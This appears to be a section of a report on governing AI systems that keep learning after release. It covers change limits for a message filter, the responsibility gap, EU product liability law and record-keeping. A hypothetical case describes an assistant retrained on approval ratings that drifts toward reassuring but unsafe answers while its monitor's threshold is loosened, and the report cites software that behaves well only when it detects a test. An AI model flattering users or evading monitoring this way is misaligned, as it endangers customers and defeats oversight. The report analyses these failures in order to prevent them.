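| What staff measure or allow to change | Approved version | Limit | Response at the limit |
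|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold, adjusted nightly | 60 | One point a night, and never below 55 or above 65 | Hold the threshold there; the compliance manager decides within one working day |
| Forbidden drafts missed in a frozen set of 2,000, tested before each monthly release | 5% | 7% | Keep the previous filter |
| Difference in wrongly blocked drafts between customers writing in their first and second languages, from 1,000 frozen drafts for each group | 1 point | 4 points | Keep the previous filter |
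| Legitimate messages blocked in live use, from a monthly audit of 800 blocked drafts | 125 per 10,000 | An estimate of 146 per 10,000 | Restore the approved filter and threshold, and stop automatic changes until staff find the cause |
| Emergency blocks on particular phrases | None | Three at once, for 14 days each | A named person renews or removes each one |

When the threshold reaches 55, the program should hold it there and not return it to 60. It has reached 55 because too many forbidden promises are getting through, and returning it to 60 would let more through. The compliance manager can have staff read doubtful messages while they look for the cause.

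The audit limit of 146 allows for sampling error in the review of 800 blocked drafts, which takes about 27 hours at two minutes each. If the true number of wrongly blocked messages has risen from 125 to 155 per 10,000, the estimate will exceed 146 about four times in five. If nothing has changed, it will exceed 146 in about one month in forty. With a stricter limit of 130, the estimate would exceed the limit by chance in about a third of months, and staff would soon learn to ignore it. The limit on missed drafts is 7 per cent for a similar reason, since a rise of two percentage points is about the smallest that can be reliably detected with 2,000 drafts.

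Changes that are safe separately can also interfere with each other. A retrained filter may score a draft at 52 that the old one scored at 60, so thresholds from 55 to 65 would no longer block the same drafts as when they were tested. Before each release, staff should adjust the new filter's scores until a threshold of 60 blocks the same share of the frozen drafts as before, then repeat the tests at 55 and 65. They should also remeasure how much the rate changes with each point of the threshold.

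Each month's training should start from the approved model and use old and new data together. *Continuous validation, re-evaluation, decommissioning* notes that full retraining can avoid biases that build up through incremental updates. The labels must still come from the weighted audits.

The plan excludes some changes, so staff need a new approval before they use the filter in another language, let it decide refund claims, give it customers' credit records, replace the underlying model, or change the target of 20 or the limits in the table. Those limits should be in a file that neither the filter nor the nightly program can edit.

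Every six months, staff compare the current filter with the approved one on all the measures, even if it has stayed within every limit. If they approve the current filter as the new baseline, they keep the original figures beside the new ones. Otherwise the number of wrongly blocked messages could rise from 125 to 145 in one period and to 165 in the next, and staff would see an acceptable increase of 20 at each review.

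## Deciding who answers for behaviour that changed after release

A compliance manager who approves a change plan signs off on behaviour that doesn't exist yet. If the system later learns to do something harmful, the manager and the engineers can truthfully say that nobody wanted or expected it. Some philosophers conclude that nobody is responsible in such cases.

### The responsibility gap

In *The Responsibility Gap* (2004), Andreas Matthias examined who is responsible for the behaviour of machines that keep learning while people use them.

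1. People are responsible for what a machine does only if they can foresee its behaviour and control it.
2. A machine that learns in use follows rules that it derived from its own experience and that nobody wrote.
3. Its maker and its operator therefore can't foresee or control what it will do.
4. So neither of them is responsible. The machine can't be responsible either, so nobody is.

Matthias thought it unrealistic to give such machines up, but keeping them would leave society with harms that the traditional idea of responsibility can't assign to anyone.

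The most common reply is that responsibility can come from an earlier choice. A driver who falls asleep has no control at the moment of the crash, but people still blame the driver for setting out exhausted. By the same reasoning, a company that deploys an adaptive system is responsible for the range of behaviour it could have expected, even if it couldn't have predicted the particular act.

What operators answer for then depends a lot on how one describes the range. A fair description is narrower than "the assistant may do harm", which is true of every assistant and would make operators responsible for everything, but broader than "the assistant will tell a customer in May that her kettle is safe", which nobody could have known. For example, training on approval favours answers that please people, even when the safe answer is unwelcome. Anyone who trains on ratings can know that beforehand.

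The third step is also too strong for most of the loops in this report. Staff who can measure drift and restore an old model have some control over what the system learns, although they use it after the system has changed. Matthias's argument applies best to an operator who can do neither, and that operator chose to release the system without these controls.

Daniel Tigard goes further in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* (2021), arguing that holding someone responsible is a flexible process that can adapt to new technology. Filippo Santoni de Sio and Giulio Mecacci reject both extremes. In *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* (2021), they separate problems that the debate had treated as one:

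- Culpability: nobody deserves blame for the harm.
- Moral accountability: nobody can explain to the people affected why it happened.
- Public accountability: nobody can explain it to the public or its institutions.
- Active responsibility: nobody regarded preventing the harm as their job.

These gaps have different causes and need different remedies, and some also occur with machines that don't learn. Compensation doesn't give an injured customer an explanation, and complete logs don't help if nobody has the job of reading them. An operator may be unable to ensure that somebody deserves blame, but it can close most of the other three gaps before release.

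### Liability without blame

European product law mostly avoids the question of blame. A manufacturer must compensate people whom a defective product injures, even if it was careful. The European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) extends this rule expressly to software, for products first sold or put into service after 8 December 2026. (The original text had 9 December, until a correction in May 2026.)

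Under the European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024, text prepared for signature), a product is defective if it isn't as safe as the public is entitled to expect or as the law requires. Article 7 requires courts to consider how the product's ability to keep learning affects its safety. Recital 13, one of the notes explaining the articles, treats providers of AI systems as manufacturers, even if customers use the system only over the internet. Under recital 32, a manufacturer that designs a product with "the ability to develop unexpected behaviour" remains liable when that behaviour causes harm.

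The previous rules, from 1985, let a manufacturer escape liability by showing that the defect probably arose after the sale. Defects in a system that learns in use would often arise then. Article 11 now rules out this defence if the defect comes from software, an update or the lack of a necessary safety update, as long as that cause is within the manufacturer's control. A manufacturer that can supply updates counts as having control, so it can't escape liability by neglecting a system it could still correct.

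Another defence still allows something like Matthias's argument. A manufacturer isn't liable if nobody could have discovered the defect given the state of scientific knowledge at release or while the product was under its control. The test is the most advanced knowledge accessible to anyone, not what the company itself knew. A company would struggle to argue that nobody could have discovered this kind of drift, because so much research on flattery and reward hacking has been published.

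A system released before the deadline initially stays under the 1985 rules. Under the recitals, a substantially modified product counts as a new one, and an AI system's continuous learning can amount to such a modification. An assistant released in November 2026 could therefore come under the new rules simply by learning, although no court has yet decided such a case.

The injured person must still prove the damage, the defect and the causal link between them. If the case is so complex that proof would be excessively difficult, showing that a defect or a causal link is likely can be enough, and the person needn't explain how the AI system works. Courts must also presume a defect if the company fails to disclose relevant evidence it was ordered to produce. The company can try to rebut either presumption.

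The directive covers death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property, and the loss of private data. It does not cover purely financial loss, breaches of privacy or discrimination. If the retailer's filter blocks a customer's valid refund, or a hiring tool ranks an applicant unfairly, that person has to rely on other laws. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) gives the example of JPMorgan, which leaves its customers to bear the losses its AI agent causes.

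In 2022 the European Commission proposed a second directive, which would have made it easier to prove claims based on a company's fault, but it withdrew the proposal in 2025. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament want new liability rules, while a leading centre-right member says the AI Act already provides a full rulebook.

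### Which countries have adopted the rules

Member states must each pass a law implementing the directive by 9 December 2026, and many are late. With less than four months to go, Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), a law firm's survey of all 27 states, found that only three had finished. Germany has since joined them; its parliament passed the law in October, according to Nicolas's *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht* (2026).

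| Stage | Member states |
|---|---|
| Law passed | Croatia, Germany, Hungary, Lithuania |
| Draft law prepared at the time of the survey | Belgium, Cyprus, Czech Republic, Denmark, Finland, Italy, Netherlands, Poland, Slovakia, Slovenia, Sweden |
| First steps taken at the time of the survey | Austria, Bulgaria, Estonia, France, Ireland, Latvia, Romania |
| No known progress at the time of the survey | Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal, Spain |

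Others may have finished since the survey, particularly Slovakia and the Netherlands, whose bills were already in parliament. Austria's consultation on its draft has since ended, on 12 November, but parliament still had no government bill on 4 December (Januschewsky, 2026, *Neue Produkthaftung*).

A delay in implementing a directive matters to injured people because they generally can't enforce it directly against a private company. Until their country passes the implementing law, a court will apply the existing national rules, interpreting them in line with the directive as far as it can.

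The national laws will also differ a little. Reed Smith notes that Finland will still exclude the defence based on the state of scientific knowledge, while Germany keeps it except for genetically engineered products. Finland and Sweden also propose a lower threshold for helping claimants with complex cases, which may conflict with the directive.

### A kettle that smelled of burning

Suppose the retailer's assistant also answers questions about the goods. The retailer rents the underlying language model from its developer and retrains it monthly on thumbs-up ratings, using the developer's servers. Another company supplies the safety monitor that checks the answers.

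When the retailer releases the assistant in January 2027, the assistant tells 99 out of 100 customers who report a burning smell from an appliance to unplug it, and tells the other one that new appliances often smell at first. That is usually true, and customers approve of hearing it twice as often as being told to send the kettle back. After four retrainings, 14 per cent of these customers get the reassuring answer. The monitor would have flagged many of those answers if its supplier had not raised the alarm threshold in March to reduce false alarms. In May, a customer accepts the assistant's reassurance and goes on using a faulty kettle, which catches fire, burns her hand and damages her kitchen.

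| | Who chose the signal? | Who could see the drift? | Who could stop it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model developer | It offered training on ratings but didn't choose them | It could have tested the retrained models, but didn't know which questions mattered to the retailer | It could have suspended the service, but had no warning |
| Retailer | It chose to train on thumbs-up ratings | It could have asked each new model the same questions about burning smells | It could have kept the January model |
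| Monitor's supplier | It chose what the monitor would flag, not what trained the model | It could have compared flags before and after its March update | It could have withdrawn that update, but not the model |
| Customers who gave ratings | They didn't | Each saw only their own conversations | They couldn't |

The retailer bears most of the responsibility because it chose the signal and could see the drift and stop it. The supplier is responsible only for making the monitor less sensitive without checking what it would miss. How much blame the supplier deserves depends partly on whether it told the retailer.

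The customers' preferences drove the whole change, but that doesn't make them responsible. They honestly rated answers that had pleased them, and no single rating made much difference. A group that submitted false ratings to make the assistant dangerous would deserve blame, but under Article 13 of the directive the retailer would still owe the injured customer full compensation.

Responsibility would shift if the facts were different. If the developer had replaced the rented model without notice, and the new version had been more reassuring from the start, the developer would answer for that behaviour because it would have chosen the training signal. The retailer would still answer for failing to test the replacement if it had the chance.

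Under the directive, the retailer is probably the assistant's manufacturer, because it built the assistant for its own use and put its own name on it. The developer and the supplier made components, and they can be liable too. The developer could argue that the fault lay in the retailer's design, which is a defence under Article 11. The supplier would have more difficulty defending itself, because courts must consider whether a product meant to prevent damage failed to do so.

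The retailer's best defence may be that a wrong answer is information, which the recitals exclude from the definition of a product. In its *Krone* judgment of 2021, the EU's Court of Justice held that a newspaper wasn't a defective product merely because it wrongly told readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for hours instead of minutes. But a newspaper doesn't rewrite its advice in response to readers' approval, and the customer could argue that the defect was in the software that produced the answer.

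If the customer wins, she can claim the full amount from any company liable for the same damage, including the kettle's manufacturer. The retailer can't avoid paying her by adding a notice that the assistant makes mistakes, although her compensation may be lower if she was careless. The company that pays her can then recover shares from the others. The one exception is that a manufacturer can agree in advance not to pursue a small software company whose component fails. If the retailer signed such an agreement with the monitor's supplier, it may have to bear the supplier's share.

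Under the AI Act, duties to prevent harm can fall on several companies. Nannini and colleagues point out that when an agent is built on another company's general-purpose model, the Act regulates both the model and the complete system. The model's developer has duties for the model. If the agent is high-risk, the provider of the complete system and the company that uses it also have duties. Meeting these duties doesn't settle who pays after an injury, so the retailer's contracts should cover both prevention and compensation.

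### Records that let someone answer

To fill in the table above, the retailer would need records that connect one answer in May to the decisions made since January.

| Record | What it should contain | What it would show about the kettle |
|---|---|---|
| Model versions | An identifier on every answer, linked to the saved model, instructions, memory and monitor in use at the time | The answer came from the fourth retrained model |
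| Signals used in each update | Where the ratings came from, their dates and number, how training weighted them, and what staff left out | Approval favoured reassurance, and no signal rewarded safe advice |
| Threshold changes | The old and new values, the time, the reason, and the person or program that made the change | The supplier raised the threshold in March |
| Alarms | Every alarm, including dismissed ones, with the response and the time it took | Flags about appliances fell sharply after March and nobody asked why |
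| Approvals | A named person, the date, the test results that person saw, and the alternatives available | Someone approved each model without seeing a test on burning smells |

Neither the assistant nor the staff whose decisions are recorded should be able to edit the records. To test the records, the retailer can pick an answer from six months ago at random and ask someone who wasn't involved to work out how it was produced. If this takes more than a day or two, something is probably missing. Reed Smith also advises companies to find out how quickly they can collect and explain such information, and to use contracts to secure access to their suppliers' information. The retailer would need the supplier's change log and the developer's promise to keep old models available.

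Under the directive, an injured person normally has three years to sue after learning of the damage, the defect and who is liable, but no more than ten years from the product's release. The ten-year limit restarts after a substantial modification and rises to 25 years for injuries that are slow to appear. The retailer should therefore keep the records for at least ten years after the last substantial modification. It can delete most of the customers' conversations much earlier, as with an agent's saved memories.

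Good records can also help someone sue the company, which gives it a reason to keep fewer. The directive reduces this incentive by having courts presume a defect if a company withholds evidence it has, or if its product lacks logging that the law requires. The incentive remains for a company with no legal duty to keep logs, because it can't withhold records it never made, although a claimant could still argue that the missing records make the case excessively difficult to prove. Regulators who want these records from companies like the retailer would have to require them.

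Naming an approver helps only if that person can refuse approval. Madeleine Clare Elish (2019) uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame for an automated system they barely controlled. A compliance manager with an hour to approve a model, no access to its test results and no authority to delay it would be in that position.

*Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), a report by the European Commission's digital department (DG CNECT), explains that the code requires developers of general-purpose AI models to allocate four responsibilities for the gravest risks: oversight, ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. Developers must also give the people who hold these responsibilities enough staff, money, information and computing power.

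At the retailer, a board member could oversee the risk, the head of machine learning could own it, the compliance manager could monitor it, and an auditor who reports to neither manager could check their work. The head of machine learning would then answer for the decision to train on approval, and the compliance manager for not asking why the number of flags had fallen.

### When good figures bring rewards

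If a named manager answers for the figures and loses a bonus when breaches rise, that manager has a reason to prevent breaches, but also a reason to record fewer of them. In *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm*, Paz (2025) applies this objection to AI regulation in general, arguing that companies adapt to the categories regulators use, so compliance can improve while the harm moves somewhere less visible. Paz bases this on complex systems theory, but other fields provide direct evidence.

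English ambulance services had a target of reaching 75 per cent of the most urgent calls within eight minutes. Gwyn Bevan and Christopher Hood report in *What's Measured Is What Matters* (2006) that inspectors found evidence that a third of the services had "corrected" longer response times to less than eight minutes. In the United States, many air-quality monitors run only every sixth day, on a published schedule. Eric Zou used satellite data in *Unwatched Pollution* (2021) to show that the air near them was significantly worse on unmonitored days. Software can change behaviour automatically when it detects monitoring, as when Volkswagen's diesel cars recognised emissions tests and reduced their pollution only during them.

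Targets can also work. Steven Kelman and John Friedman (2009) studied a rule requiring English emergency departments to deal with patients within four hours. Waits fell dramatically, and the researchers found no evidence of the harmful side effects they looked for. The objection is therefore a reason to check the figures against other evidence, but not a reason to stop setting targets.

Under the retailer's change plan, a little manipulation can be enough to hide a problem. The plan's limit is 146 wrongly blocked messages per 10,000, which corresponds to 233 in the monthly audit of 800 drafts. If the true number has risen to 155 per 10,000, readers will typically find 248. Someone who wanted to avoid stopping the program would only need to relabel 15 doubtful drafts as forbidden to bring the count down to the limit. They might not think of this as cheating, because they could defend each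 decision by itself.

A second reader who checked 100 of the drafts marked as forbidden would probably see only two or three of those 15, too few to distinguish from honest disagreement. Removing the motive would be better. The readers should report to the auditor, not to a manager whose bonus depends on the result, and they shouldn't know how close the count is to the limit. The retailer also shouldn't pay bonuses for low figures on any measure it relies on to find problems. It could reward staff who report faults instead. That might produce some trivial reports, but they would do less damage than a hidden fault.

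Some checks should come from outside the department that produces the figures, as Zou's satellite data did. The retailer could use the refund ledger and complaints to a consumer body. Product liability is another outside check, because an injured customer can win even if every compliance figure was within its limit. Following the rules is a defence only if the rules themselves caused the defect. But liability is a very slow signal. The customer with the burnt hand has up to three years to sue, by which time the system could have gone through another 36 monthly retrainings.
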